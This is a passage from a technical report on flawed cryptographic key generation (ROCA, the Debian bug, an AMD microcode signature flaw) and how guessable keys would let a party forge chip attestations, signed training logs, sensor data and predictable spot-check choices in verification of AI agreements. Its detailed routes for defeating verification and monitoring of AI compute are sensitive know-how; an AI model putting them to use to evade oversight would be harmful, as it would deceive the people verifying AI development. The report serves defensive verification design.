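| 2,048 | 971 | 512 | 21 billion | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 | 971 | 768 | 8 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10²⁵ years | $8 × 10²⁷ |
| 4,096 | 1,962 | 1,024 | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 billion years | $370 billion |

These 2017 figures are worst cases, and the average is half as much. The work splits perfectly between machines, so a thousand cores would need at most about seven weeks to break a 2,048-bit key. An attacker who already owned the hardware and broke many keys would pay mainly for electricity, which Nemec and colleagues put at up to $944 per key. Breaking a properly generated 2,048-bit key would take about 6 quadrillion processor-years by Švenda's figures.

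Some longer keys were easier to break than shorter ones, because the library used one M for a whole range of key lengths and then switched to a larger one. Every length from 992 to 1,952 bits used the same 475-bit M. A 1,024-bit key needs an M′ of at least 256 bits, so the attacker can discard almost half of M and with it most of the guesses. A 1,280-bit key needs at least 320 bits, so the attacker can discard less and must make many more guesses. For a 2,048-bit key the library used a 971-bit M, of which the attacker needs only a little over half, so these keys were easier to break than 1,280-bit ones. At 1,952 bits even the whole 475-bit M was too small, and the method failed. *ROCA* (2017), the disclosure page of Masaryk University's CRoCS research centre, listed 512 to 704, 992 to 1,216 and 1,984 to 2,144 bits as the practical ranges for the attack. Most users had 2,048-bit keys, which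 fell within the last range.

The figures for 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys come from randomly chosen keys that the team factored. The team extrapolated the 2,048-bit figure of 141 years from easier keys. They generated 137,000 keys on an affected card, used the exported private keys to pick the 24 that would be quickest to break, and broke each within a week. The extrapolation seems safe because the time per guess hardly varies and the number of guesses is known exactly.

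Bernstein and Lange reconstructed the attack before the paper came out, using the announcement and the published test for weak keys. They had the main ideas within a day and, after less than a week of part-time work, a program 5 to 25% faster than the original. The discoverers confirmed that an earlier version worked on real Infineon keys.

A master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *ROCA rünnaku optimiseerimine (CVE-2017-15361)*, achieved a larger gain, cutting the worst case for a 2,048-bit key from 140.8 processor-years to 35.2 for 90% of keys and to 70.4 for the rest. The notes to brunoproduit's code, *Implementation of the ROCA attack (CVE-2017-15361)*, explain the source of such a gain. On one model of Infineon card, the reduced exponent the attacker must guess always had the same leading bit and was usually even. Each regularity halves the search. These chips were thus even less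 random than the discoverers had assumed, though other models may not have the same regularities.

Goodin (2017), in *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed*, reports Bernstein and Lange's estimate that graphics cards could lower the average cost further, to $2,000 in energy, though nobody had built such a system.

An attacker exploiting ROCA must spend computing time on each key separately, whereas with the Debian bug one precomputed list was enough to break any number of keys. This protects a large population of ordinary users fairly well, but it does little to protect a single valuable key, such as the one a TPM uses to sign its attestations.

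### What the flaw hit

Because the fingerprint works on public keys, Nemec and colleagues could search large collections for keys generated by the flawed library. Where no collection existed, they tested the devices they could obtain.

| Where they looked | Sample | Keys or devices with the fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian identity cards | 130,152 randomly chosen citizens | 71,417 (55%) |
| Estonian e-residents (foreigners with an Estonian digital identity) | 4,414 people | 4,414 (100%) |
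| Estonian mobile ID | 30,471 people | 0 |
| TPMs | 41 laptop models | 10 (24%) |
| PGP keys for email and signatures | About 9 million keys | 2,892 |
| Login keys of developers on GitHub | 4.7 million keys | 447 |
| Signing keys for Java packages on Maven | 16,959 keys | 5 |
| Web certificates | Over 100 million certificates | 15 distinct keys |
| Certification authorities that browsers trust | 173 root and 1,869 intermediate certificates | 0 |
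| Popular Android apps | 1,080 apps | 0 |
| Payment cards | 13 cards | 0 |

The Estonian samples are the strongest evidence, because the team could draw citizens at random from Estonia's public directory. The 41 laptops were whatever models the team could test, so the 24% is only a rough guide to TPMs in general. All the Infineon TPMs they found in laptops introduced in 2013 or later had the flaw. Version 1.2 of the TPM standard allows only 2,048-bit RSA keys, so the owner of such a laptop could not switch to a safer key length.

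The evidence for other identity documents is thin because no large public collections of their keys exist. The researchers examined a few physical cards from three more countries and found the fingerprint on two from Slovakia, where the cards make signatures that legally replace handwritten ones. Two cards are too few to tell whether the flaw affected all Slovak cards or only one production series.

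Most of the PGP keys came from the YubiKey 4, a small USB token made by Yubico. Keys with the fingerprint became common from July 2015, around the time the token went on sale, and 436 of them had a reference to it in the owner's details. PGP keys made with GnuPG had escaped the Debian bug, but users who switched to generating keys on a certified security token for extra protection got weaker keys. Only 956 of the 2,892 keys were short enough to break in practice, because many YubiKey owners had chosen 4,096 bits.

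On GitHub, 237 of the 447 keys were 2,048 bits long. Some belonged to developers who could change widely used software, including projects that more than 50,000 users had bookmarked. An attacker with such a key could have submitted code in the developer's name. The five Maven keys were all 4,096 bits long, and little other software relied on the packages they signed, so the practical risk was small.

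The team had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys when it announced the flaw, roughly the same as the number of identity cards Estonia later suspended. The researchers thought the true total might be a hundred or a thousand times larger. In their paper, they estimated that "at least tens of millions" of devices were affected. Some of these devices may be older than 2012. Goodin reports that independent researchers found the weakness in smart cards that Gemalto had issued since 2008 and that Microsoft and other companies used for employee logins.

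It was hard to tell from a product's description whether it had the flaw. Infineon's library was optional, and some manufacturers bought the bare chip and wrote their own code. Nemec and colleagues checked six programmable smart cards with Infineon chips, and two produced weak keys. None of the 13 payment cards they checked had the flaw's fingerprint, though six had Infineon chips. Yubico and Gemalto sold affected products under their own names, so their customers had no obvious reason to read an Infineon warning.

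The 15 web keys had the fingerprint, and nearly all of them belonged to pages about industrial control systems. Most had leading digits well outside the range that Infineon's cards and TPMs produce. The researchers inferred that an implementation other than the known library probably built its primes with the same structure. They never identified it, so nobody could have traced it by looking for Infineon's name on a parts list.

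ROCA keys still turn up. The table of weaknesses in *DROIDCCT* (2026), a very large study of how devices perform cryptographic operations, lists 2 for ROCA keys and 0 for keys from the Debian bug.

### What escaped

The flaw affected only RSA keys that the library itself had generated. Many Infineon chips can also use elliptic-curve keys, which were safe from ROCA. An elliptic-curve private key is a random number within a fixed range, so the chip needs no primes and the faulty step never runs. CRoCS found no problem with how the same library generated these keys. U2F login tokens were unaffected because the U2F standard allows only elliptic curves. Estonia replaced its certificates with elliptic-curve ones on the cards people already had.

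Keys made elsewhere and then copied onto the chip were safe for the same reason. The researchers know of no weakness in how the chip stored or used them. Yubico had recommended generating PGP keys on a computer and importing them so that users could keep a backup, and this advice also happened to protect those who followed it from ROCA.

None of the 30,471 Estonian mobile identities had the ROCA fingerprint. People use these from a phone instead of the plastic card, so their keys presumably came from other code. Estonia therefore had a second system that still worked, but only because its suppliers happened to use a different key generator.

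The elliptic-curve part of the chips was safe from ROCA but had a different flaw. Švenda's list of flaws in security hardware includes EUCLeak, found in 2024, in which Infineon chips leak secrets through electromagnetic emissions during signing. Unlike with ROCA, the attacker has to hold the device and measure it. The two flaws came from different parts of Infineon's code, and the change that avoided ROCA did not prevent EUCLeak.

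### Whether anyone used it earlier

The researchers proved that an outsider can factor these keys. It is unknown whether anyone did so before 2017. Bernstein and Lange's "best guess" is that serious attackers had discovered the flaw years earlier and were quietly exploiting it. They point out that the 2016 comparison of key generators had already shown Infineon's keys to be visibly non-random, and that anyone looking at the keys could have noticed this. Their own work supports the guess, since the two of them reconstructed the attack in a week alongside other work. But they started from a strong hint that an attack existed, and an earlier attacker would have had to suspect one without that hint. They offer no forged signature or stolen secret as evidence of earlier exploitation.

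"The Return of Coppersmith's Attack" also notes that the choice of 65537 could have been a deliberate weakness, which a manufacturer could pass off as an innocent mistake. The paper reports no evidence that distinguishes the two explanations. A designer who wanted to save computation could easily have made the same choice without checking how few remainders the powers of 65537 reach.

Estonian officials said large-scale vote fraud was "not conceivable" because generating a private key took so much money and computing power. According to SecurityWeek's *Experts Find Faster Way to Exploit Infineon Chip Crypto Flaw*, this claim relied on an estimate of about $80,000 per card, or €60 billion for all of them, which was based on an early version of the attack. Bernstein and Lange replied that the real cost was thousands of times lower and that attacking a tenth of the cards might be enough to swing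 an election.

The officials' price was clearly too high, but they had a point about scale. At the 2017 average of 70 processor-years per key, breaking 75,000 cards would take more than 5 million processor-years, or a million cores running for five years. The electricity alone would cost about $35 million. Few attackers could have done that unnoticed. A targeted attack was much more feasible, since forging the signature of one official or company director would have cost about $20,000 in rented computing, and the public key was in Estonia's directory.

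The lack of known cases is only weak evidence against such targeted attacks, because the forged signatures would look genuine and leave no trace on the card or in the directory.

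## What guessable keys do to attestation chips, signed logs and sensors

Anyone who computes a device's private key can sign whatever the device could sign. The damage to verification depends on what the verifier infers from the signature and whether other evidence bears on the same fact. Forging a power reading is risky if an inspector can check the meter in person, but forging a statement about which software a chip ran is safer because software leaves few traces outside the chip.

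### The keys inside a TPM

A computer with a TPM hashes each piece of software before running it, beginning with the firmware, and passes the hash to the TPM. The TPM keeps these hashes in registers that software can add to but cannot overwrite. To add a hash, the TPM hashes the register's old contents with the new one, so the result depends on which programs ran and in what order. When a verifier sends a challenge, the TPM signs the challenge and the register values with an attestation key. The verifier checks the signature and compares the values with those that approved software would produce.

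The verifier also needs to know that the attestation key belongs to a real TPM rather than a program imitating one. The endorsement key, which the manufacturer embeds in the chip, provides this assurance. Nemec and colleagues worked out what an attacker could do after computing each kind of key in a TPM with the ROCA flaw.

| Key | Origin | Normal use | What someone who computes it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
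| Endorsement key | The manufacturer embeds it for the life of the chip | Identifies a genuine TPM | Pass off a key made in ordinary software as a TPM's attestation key |
| Storage root key | The TPM generates it when an owner takes control of the chip | Encrypts other private keys for storage outside the chip | Decrypt those keys, which can include attestation keys |
| Attestation key | The TPM holds it for signing reports | Signs the register values | Sign a false report directly |

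Nemec and colleagues describe an attacker who creates a key pair on an ordinary computer and signs it with the endorsement key, so that remote systems trust it. But in the TPMs that Nvidia puts in its network switches, the endorsement key can decrypt but not sign. A certifying authority typically tests such a chip by encrypting a secret to its endorsement key, then certifies the new attestation key if the chip returns the secret. Someone who has computed the endorsement key can decrypt the secret on any computer, so the authority certifies a key that has never been inside a TPM. Nvidia avoids part of this problem by certifying the attestation key at the factory. A forger would then have to compute the attestation key itself, unless some other authority still accepts the endorsement key as proof.

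The storage root key is easy to overlook because it never signs a report. But a TPM has little room, so it keeps most of its private keys outside the chip, encrypted and protected by the storage root key. If the storage root key is guessable, an attestation key stored this way is exposed too, even if it came from a sound generator.

Outsiders would have had some trouble exploiting ROCA in TPMs because the chips' public keys are not in any public directory, but a prover can read the public keys from its own machines. It might also own enough computers to do the work itself, and would then pay mainly for electricity. At the 2017 figures, that averages less than $500 for each 2,048-bit key, so computing one private key for each of 1,000 servers would have cost under $500,000 in electricity.

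With those keys, the prover could falsely report that a server runs the approved monitoring software. It could also hide that servers had moved to a secret site by having a small computer at the declared site answer every challenge with the servers' keys. Checking a chip's location by how fast it answers would not expose this, because the answers would come from the declared site. An inspector counting the servers would expose it, and a power meter probably would too, unless the prover kept up the declared site's power consumption in some other way.

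Guessable keys could also hurt the prover, because TPMs protect secrets as well as sign reports. Nemec and colleagues expected that an attacker could decrypt a stolen laptop's disk protected by a flawed TPM and a PIN, though they did not test this. A company that protected its model weights with the same chips would want the flaw fixed, at least on the machines that hold the weights.

### How AI chips and server processors attest

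Nvidia's AI chips follow a similar pattern. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed the H100's process from patents, talks, the open part of Nvidia's driver and their own experiments (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*). They found that Nvidia burns an identity key into each chip at manufacture. Each time the chip starts, it derives a separate attestation key and uses the identity key to sign a certificate for it. The full chain has five certificates, running from the attestation key's through the identity key's to Nvidia's root. The attestation report contains 64 records, each with a hash of some firmware or setting. The verifier asks an online Nvidia service whether any certificate has been withdrawn, checks the signature, and compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU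 Attestation Example* describes the same process for a single chip of the newer Blackwell generation.

An AI chip cannot protect a workload alone. It works with a server processor that uses Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP to isolate a virtual machine from whoever operates the computer. These processors issue their own attestations.

| Hardware | Long-lived secret | Key that signs the report |
|---|---|---|
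| Nvidia H100 | Identity key that Nvidia burns into the chip | The chip derives it at each start |
| Nvidia GB200 switch tray | Identity keys in several small security chips and a TPM | The same identity keys |
| Intel processor with TDX | Provisioning certification key, which Intel certifies | Protected Intel software on the machine generates it |
| AMD processor with SEV-SNP | Secret unique to the chip | The chip derives it from the secret and the versions of its firmware |

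For the Intel row, Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide describes how the protected software signs a virtual machine's report, and the security company enclaive describes where the signing key comes from. The AMD row follows *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, from the documentation of the security company Edgeless Systems.

The effect of a guessable key depends on how the chip gets its signing key. A key derived from a secret is no harder to guess than that secret, so a factory mistake that made the secret guessable would weaken every report the chip signs. AMD's derived key changes with the firmware, so a forger who computed only that key could imitate the chip at only one firmware level. Intel's signing key depends on the random numbers available on the customer's machine when the software creates it, so a good factory process does not guarantee a good key. Nvidia's ConnectX-9 network adapters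 also generate certificates each time they start, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

ROCA could not have affected the signing keys in the Intel and AMD processors or in Nvidia's switch tray, because they are all ECDSA keys. But ECDSA needs a fresh nonce for every signature. If the random number generator fails years after the factory made a strong key, a single signed report can expose the key, just as one login could expose a strong DSA key on an affected Debian machine.

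Guessing a key higher in the chain would allow much broader forgeries. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a root key and an intermediate key for each product line, both 4,096-bit RSA keys. The Siena line uses the Genoa line's root keys. Someone who computed the intermediate key could certify any number of chips that AMD never made. Nothing suggests that AMD generated these keys badly, and even keys with the ROCA flaw would have taken far too much computation to break at that length. But the root certificates last 25 years, so a mistake could stay hidden for a long time.

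Faking a whole AI server may require keys from two vendors. When a customer asks Intel's attestation service to check a server with an Nvidia chip, the service verifies the processor's report itself and forwards the chip's report to Nvidia. In the arrangement Gu and colleagues describe, the check on the AI chip runs inside the protected virtual machine. A verifier who looked only at the processor's report and trusted the software inside to have checked the AI chip would be easier to deceive, because anyone who could forge that report could claim that the software had found a genuine, correctly configured chip.

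*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". The verifier now has to trust the vendor's endorsements, supply chain and handling of keys.

The most valuable records to forge in an AI agreement would be those of what the chips computed. Baker and colleagues propose that chips sign workload certificates, which state, for example, that a model came from particular code and data. A prover with the chips' keys could train a prohibited model and sign certificates for a permitted one of the same size. Power meters would show a busy data centre in either case. Reruns are better evidence, because the verifier can ask for intermediate results from the declared training run and repeat a segment to check that it leads from one result to the next. The prover would need results from a run that never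 happened, and the straightforward way to get them is to do the run. This defence is incomplete. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns as a problem that still needs research.

### Signed logs and their witnesses

A data centre's log might record which jobs ran, on which chips and when. To make later changes visible, the logging device chains the entries. It hashes the first entry, then hashes that result together with the second entry, and so on. The device signs the latest hash, called the head, with its private key.

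A toy hash function shows the effect. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new entry and keep the remainder on division by 101. Start from 0 and log the entries 12, 5 and 30. The hashes are 12, then 7 × 12 + 5 = 89, then 7 × 89 + 30 = 653, which leaves 47. The device signs 47. If someone later changes the second entry from 5 to 6, the hashes become 12, 90 and 54. The signature on 47 doesn't fit the altered log, and without the private key nobody can sign 54. (With this toy it would be easy to find other entries that lead back to 47. A real hash function rules that out in practice.)

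A prover that has computed the key can sign 54. It then has two complete histories, each with a valid chain and a valid signature, and can show the verifier either one. The forged history might leave out a month of training or show the chips idle, and nothing in either history identifies the real one.

In *KNOX* (2026), a design for supervising generative models, a protected virtual machine generates a signing key when it starts, and the hardware attests to that key once. The key then signs the record of each run, so the hardware doesn't have to be asked every time. The verifier recalculates the chain and classes each record as complete, unfinished or tampered with. If the start-up key were guessable, invented records should pass as complete and trace back to the genuine attestation. Many virtual machines start from identical copies, much like Ryan Finnie's servers, so they depend heavily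 on a good source of random numbers at start-up.

The best evidence against a second history is an earlier head that the prover can no longer alter. If the verifier wrote down 47 last month, a log that now leads to 54 has changed. The verifier can also share the head with outsiders, called witnesses. Each witness remembers the last head it approved. Before signing a new one, it asks for proof that the new log only adds entries to the old. If the verifier accepts only heads signed by three of five witnesses, a prover with the log's key could still sign a second history, but the witnesses would refuse to sign it.

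The web has used such a system, Certificate Transparency, for more than a decade. Browsers recognise websites by certificates, which many authorities can issue. In 2011 an intruder at one of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar, issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Certificate Transparency makes such certificates hard to hide. Authorities submit certificates to public logs, and Chrome and Safari reject a certificate unless several logs have signed a promise to list it. Anyone can then search the logs for certificates that should not exist. The researchers who discovered ROCA used the logs to look for weak web keys.

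These logs arrange their entries in a tree, which makes them faster to check than a simple chain. The log hashes the entries, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. It signs that hash as the head. With a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to show that a particular certificate is in the log. A similarly short proof shows that today's tree contains everything in last week's tree.

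A log operator, or anyone with its key, could still show one tree to a victim and another to everyone else. Each tree would pass every check on its own, so someone has to compare the tree heads that different people receive. The original design did not specify how to do this, and web browsers have relied mostly on requiring several logs.

In May 2020, the certificate company DigiCert announced that intruders had exploited a flaw in its server-management software and might have obtained the signing key of one of its logs. DigiCert did not think anyone had used the key to sign a false promise. Even if someone had, browsers would also have required a promise from another log.

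Witnesses are useful for AI agreements because they do not need to see the log. A head and the proofs are only hashes, so a rival government can act as a witness without learning what the data centre computes. But witnesses have keys of their own, and if those keys came from the same faulty generator as the log's, the forger can sign for the witnesses too. Witnesses also check only that the log is consistent, so a prover that knows the log's key can submit false entries from the start and collect signatures on them from honest witnesses. It would have to invent the false history before it knew which entries the verifier would later compare with meter readings or ask staff about. This is much harder than rewriting a log after learning what the verifier has found.

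### Cameras and meters

A sensor signs its data with a key to show that the data came from that device, such as a power meter or a camera in a server hall. Anyone with the key could sign low power readings during a large training run, or images of an untouched server hall while workers removed chips. The forger would also have to replace the real data with the false data, which is easy if the data travels over the prover's own network. This is harder if the device also keeps a copy in sealed memory for an inspector to collect later, because the two versions would differ.

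Camera makers have been trying to sign photographs for two decades, with mixed results. Canon offered police and news photographers a system that attached authentication data to each picture. In 2010 the Russian software company ElcomSoft announced that it could extract the secret keys and forge this data. On some models every camera had the same key, so opening one camera compromised all the others. A few months later ElcomSoft extracted the key from Nikon's system and produced altered photographs that Nikon's own software accepted as genuine. In both cases the keys were hard to guess but badly hidden. If the keys had been guessable, an attacker could have forged photographs without opening a camera.

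Nikon's next attempt failed even though no key leaked and every signature was genuine. Its Z6III camera signed pictures under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where an image comes from. In September 2025 a photographer found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would blend an unsigned picture with a new one and sign the result. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates. A signature does not show that a sensor is measuring the right thing, so a power meter could fail in the same way if the prover clamped it around the wrong cable.

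Nuclear inspectors have dealt with such problems for longer than anyone in AI governance. The IAEA installs cameras in sealed housings at nuclear plants, and its newer cameras sign and encrypt each image internally. Inspectors also count and measure each plant's nuclear material to check the amount it declares. Cameras and seals mainly save them from measuring everything again on every visit. If a camera fails, or the inspectors stop trusting its pictures, they can measure the material again.

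If a camera at a nuclear site fails, inspectors can still weigh the uranium. An AI verifier would often have no such fallback, because a computation leaves the chips looking the same as before. The verifier can count the chips again, which helps against smuggling, but power records show only how hard the chips worked. To find out what they computed in the past, it would need people who remember or stored results that it could check by rerunning the computation. Forged sensor data would therefore do more lasting harm in an AI agreement than in a nuclear one.

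### The verifier's own random numbers

The prover can also exploit predictable random numbers from the verifier, even when every device has a perfect key. A prover that can work out next month's challenges can have the genuine chip sign the answers now, then switch to other software and submit those valid signatures when the challenges arrive.

If the verifier's challenges came from a generator as bad as Debian's, with 32,767 possible streams, the prover could collect answers to the first challenge of every stream in advance. At one answer per second, this would take about nine hours. Intel's attestation service puts a time limit on its challenges, which catches slow answers but not prepared ones.

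Some current tools do not need the verifier's challenge. On Nvidia's GB200 switch tray, the security chip signs a 256-bit number, which the tray's management controller generates if the user doesn't supply one. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* shows a command that creates the random number on the machine being checked. This is reasonable for a customer who wants to check a rented server. But in an AI agreement the prover would control the machine, so a verifier that accepted such a report could not tell whether it was new.

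Verifiers also use random numbers to decide what to check. Suppose a prover cheats in 20 of a training run's 1,000 segments, and the verifier reruns 50 segments (5%) chosen at random. Each cheated segment has a 95% chance of escaping, so the chance that all 20 escape is about 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and the verifier catches the prover about 64% of the time. If the prover cheats to the same extent in four runs, its chance of escaping every time is below 2%. A government that would face serious consequences if caught might well decide against cheating, even though the verifier reruns only 5% of the segments.

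If the prover can foresee the 50 choices, it can cheat in the other 950 segments without ever being caught. Even a verifier that reran 90% of the segments, which would take an enormous amount of computation, would leave 100 in which the prover could cheat safely.

Over time, partly predictable choices are nearly as bad as fully predictable ones. With 32,767 possible lists of segments, the prover cannot avoid them all on the first run. But the first list the verifier uses will almost certainly reveal which random stream produced it. If the verifier's program continues from the same stream, the prover knows every later choice. The verifier would notice nothing odd, since over many runs it would still pick each segment about 5% of the time.

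The same weakness would affect checks on the verification hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest in-depth tests on a random one in 1,000 finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. (Their footnote labels the formula as the chance of catching none, but the number is right.) They also want each customer to receive a random mix of devices, so that nobody can plan to buy the whole compromised batch. Both measures fail against someone who can predict the random choices.

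The verifier may also hold signing keys. In one scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, AI chips slow down unless the verifier regularly sends them a signed confirmation that they comply. A prover that could compute the verifier's key could sign its own confirmations.

### Why the forgeries pass

A guessable key causes no errors, because a forger who guesses it is using the correct key. Most equipment failures are easy to notice. A dead meter sends no readings, and a damaged file fails its check.

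Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results that software reports when a verifier checks an Nvidia chip. They show whether the signature is valid, whether the certificates are genuine and current, whether the challenge matches, and whether the measurements equal the reference values. The software combines them into one overall result, true or false. A forger with the chip's attestation key passes every test, so the overall result is "true" and the verifier has no failed check to investigate. The certificate is the real one, and Nvidia has no reason to have revoked it. The forger includes the right challenge and copies the reference values, which Nvidia provides to verifiers anyway.

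A known flaw also helps a prover who wants to disown real evidence. If an authentic log shows a violation, the prover can claim that the signing key was weak and that a rival government forged the entry. The verifier would have to answer with evidence that does not depend on the key.

| Evidence | What it could contradict | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips and servers | Reports from machines that do not exist or have moved | What the chips compute |
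| Inspectors reading a sealed meter on site | False power readings sent over a network | A prohibited run that uses as much power as the declared one |
| Reruns on the verifier's own computers | False claims about how the prover trained a model | Work the prover never declared |
| Records already in the verifier's hands | A log that the prover has since rewritten | Entries that were false from the start |
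| Satellite images | An undeclared data centre, or a "closed" one that still gives off heat | Nearly everything inside the building |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any false claim that staff know about | Violations that only a few loyal people know about |

Reruns avoid the problem of weak device keys, but the verifier must still choose segments unpredictably. The verifier could do this without software by rolling dice in front of witnesses. Satellite images and interviews need no random numbers, but Baker and colleagues regard satellite images only as a supplement and say that how well interviews work depends on how well accomplices can lie.

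The evidence in the table is mostly coarse. On-chip attestation appeals to negotiators because it could show which code and data a chip used without revealing them to the other side. If a flaw in key generation discredited attestation, inspectors could still establish that the declared chips were in the building and drawing power, but they would struggle to show that the chips had been used to train the permitted model.

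## How to trace shared key generators through a verification design

A verifier can look for shared key generators before anyone finds a flaw in one. For each piece of evidence, it traces the key that the evidence relies on back to the code and physical noise that produced that key. Brand names are a poor guide to either, so the verifier has to ask suppliers detailed questions and collect the answers in one table.

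### The procedure

1. List every piece of evidence that has a signature or depends on a random choice. Include the verifier's own challenges, its choice of segments to rerun, and the signatures on firmware updates.
2. For each key, record where it originated, which library and version generated it, which random source supplied the numbers, who certified it, and which code checks its signatures. For ECDSA and DSA keys, also record where the signature nonces come from.
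3. Add a row for each key higher up in a certificate chain, because anyone who computes such a key can certify devices that do not exist.
4. Group the rows that have an entry in common. One row can belong to several groups.
5. For each group, assume that the shared item has a flaw. Write down what the prover could forge and which evidence from outside the group could contradict it.
6. Go through the table again whenever a supplier changes a version or someone publishes a flaw.

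It matters where a key was generated, because two identical devices can have keys from different generators. Only some of Estonia's identity cards had the ROCA fingerprint, and Nemec and colleagues concluded that the cards had generated some of the keys themselves and other equipment had generated the rest.

The firmware version matters too. In the same survey, Infineon TPMs with firmware version 3.19 or older produced sound keys, while those with 4.32 or newer produced weak ones. A table that listed only "Infineon TPM" would put both in one group.

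The last field, the code that checks the signatures, matters because a faulty check can accept a signature that was not made with the real key, and one program often checks the signatures of many devices. This field is easy to leave out because it has nothing to do with how the key was made.

Some suppliers will refuse to answer, and others won't know. The cautious entry in either case is "unknown", and all the unknown rows should count as one group until evidence separates them. This may make a design look worse than it is, but it gives suppliers a reason to answer.

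### One library under several brands

The library column can be hard to fill in, as ROCA shows. Infineon supplied its library only as compiled code, even for certification, so the companies that sold it inside their own products could not have read the source code to see how it constructed primes.

The chip maker's name is easier to find, because many smart cards store production data that includes the chip's maker and date. But Infineon's library was optional, so a trace that stopped at the chip would have flagged cards that never used the library.

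Certification reports give another clue, but they can show only that a product may use a library. Establishing whether it did takes the device maker or a test of the keys. Nemec and colleagues found references to the library in reports for several countries' electronic passports. EMVCo, the body responsible for the chip standard for payment cards, had also approved the library for those cards, yet none of the payment cards in the survey had the fingerprint.

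The correct library name may not be enough to reveal a shared flaw, since the weak web keys in the survey apparently came from a different implementation of the same method. The table should therefore also name the method that turns random numbers into a key. Two libraries that use the same published method belong in one group for flaws in the method and in separate groups for programming errors.

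### Shared parts in current data-centre hardware

Many large chips contain a root of trust, a small block that starts before the rest of the chip, hashes the firmware and signs the result. Designing one well is expensive, so companies have a reason to share designs. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. The CHIPS Alliance, the hardware group that publishes it, wants companies to be able to reuse it "across CSPs [cloud service providers], products, and vendors". Two competing chips could therefore produce their attestations with the same circuit.

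Caliptra reuses other projects' work. According to the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification*, Caliptra's processor core and SHA-256 hashing circuit come from separate open-source projects. Its built-in random number generator combines two existing blocks, one that collects and tests physical noise and one that turns the noise into random numbers. The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification* refers to separate technical documents for these blocks. One of these documents has the same title as OpenTitan's *ENTROPY_SRC HWIP Technical Specification*, and the two projects' descriptions of how the block connects to its noise source match almost word for word. The code therefore almost certainly comes from OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust.

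OpenTitan has put the noise-collecting block into its Earl Grey chip. The description of the other block also appears in the code of a third open-source project, Open Se Cura, as the *CSRNG HWIP Technical Specification*. A design flaw in either block could therefore affect chips whose makers have no business connection with each other.

The chip maker still supplies part of the generator, so a trace of a Caliptra chip needs several entries.

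| Item | Who supplies it | What chips could share |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit that produces the physical noise | The chip maker | Usually one chip design, or several if the maker reuses the circuit |
| Blocks that test the noise and generate random numbers | Caliptra, or the chip maker if it uses its own generator | All chips that use Caliptra's generator |
| 512-bit seed for the secret that identifies the device | The chip maker | Chips whose seeds come from the same factory equipment |
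| 256-bit key that protects such secrets inside the chip | The chip maker, ideally just before manufacture | All chips of one design, unless the key comes from a circuit that differs from chip to chip |

The third row matters most for attestation because the chip's identity depends on that seed. Chips with perfect random number generators could all have guessable identities if a factory computer generated their seeds badly. If one contractor generated seeds for two chip makers, neither chip's design documents would show the connection.

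The firmware needs an entry as well. The start command for Caliptra's generator has an option to use a seed of zero and no physical noise. Such options are useful for testing because a known seed gives a known output. If firmware used the option by mistake when generating keys, every chip with that firmware would start from the same seed, even though the noise circuit would still work and pass its tests.

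A failing random number generator would do less damage to Caliptra's ECDSA signatures, because the chip computes each nonce from the private key and the message instead of drawing it at random. In the table, the nonces therefore belong with the private key, not the generator.

Many server components request evidence from each other using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from the industry body DMTF. One component sends a challenge, and the other returns certificates and signed measurements. DMTF's open-source implementation, libspdm, relies on a separate library such as OpenSSL or Mbed TLS for its cryptography. A network adapter and an AI chip from different companies could therefore contain the same code for handling messages and checking signatures. Using the same standard doesn't create this link if each company wrote its own implementation, because they would then share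 the message format but not the bugs.

OpenSSL can appear several times in one design, for example in a device's firmware, on the server that keeps the log and in the verifier's own software. The table needs to list who distributed each copy, as well as its version. Debian introduced its bug by changing its own OpenSSL package, so two machines with the same OpenSSL version could have had very different generators.

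Key generators that use different libraries can still share a source of randomness in the processor. Intel and AMD processors have two instructions that return random numbers. RDRAND gives the output of a generator inside the processor, and RDSEED gives values meant for seeding other generators. Operating systems normally mix these values with noise from other sources, which limits the harm if one instruction fails. A protected virtual machine has fewer alternatives because most other noise reaches it through the host computer, which the prover controls in an AI agreement.

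Verification research may increase this sharing. One of the research goals Baker and colleagues list is an open-source, highly vetted set of security designs that the leading AI chips would adopt. Those chips would form one very large group in the table.

### Two AMD flaws from 2025

AMD's processors provided two examples of shared faults in 2025, one in the code that checks signatures and the other in a source of random numbers.

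The first involved microcode, a layer of instructions inside the processor that AMD can update after sale. A processor should load an update only if AMD has signed it. Google's security team found that the signature check was flawed in every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 4 and told AMD in September 2024. AMD sent its customers a fix that December, and the companies announced the flaw on 3 February 2025. Solar Designer (2025) reposted Google's announcement to a public security mailing list under the title *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* and added Google's explanation of the cause in March.

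Before checking a signature, the processor shortens the update to a small check value. For this step AMD used CMAC, a function that two parties who share a secret key normally use to authenticate messages to each other. CMAC processes a message block by block, encrypting a running value with the secret key at each step. Only someone who has the key can construct a message that produces a chosen check value.

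A toy version starts from 0 and, for each block, adds the block, multiplies by a secret key of 5 and keeps the remainder on division by 101. A genuine update with the blocks 12 and 30 gives 5 × 12 = 60, then 5 × (60 + 30) = 450, which leaves 46. AMD signs 46. A forger who knows the key begins a malicious update with the block 20, which gives 100. The second block must then bring the sum to 90, as in the genuine update. The block 91 does this, because 100 + 91 = 191, which leaves 90. The malicious update therefore ends at 46 too, and AMD's signature is valid for it.

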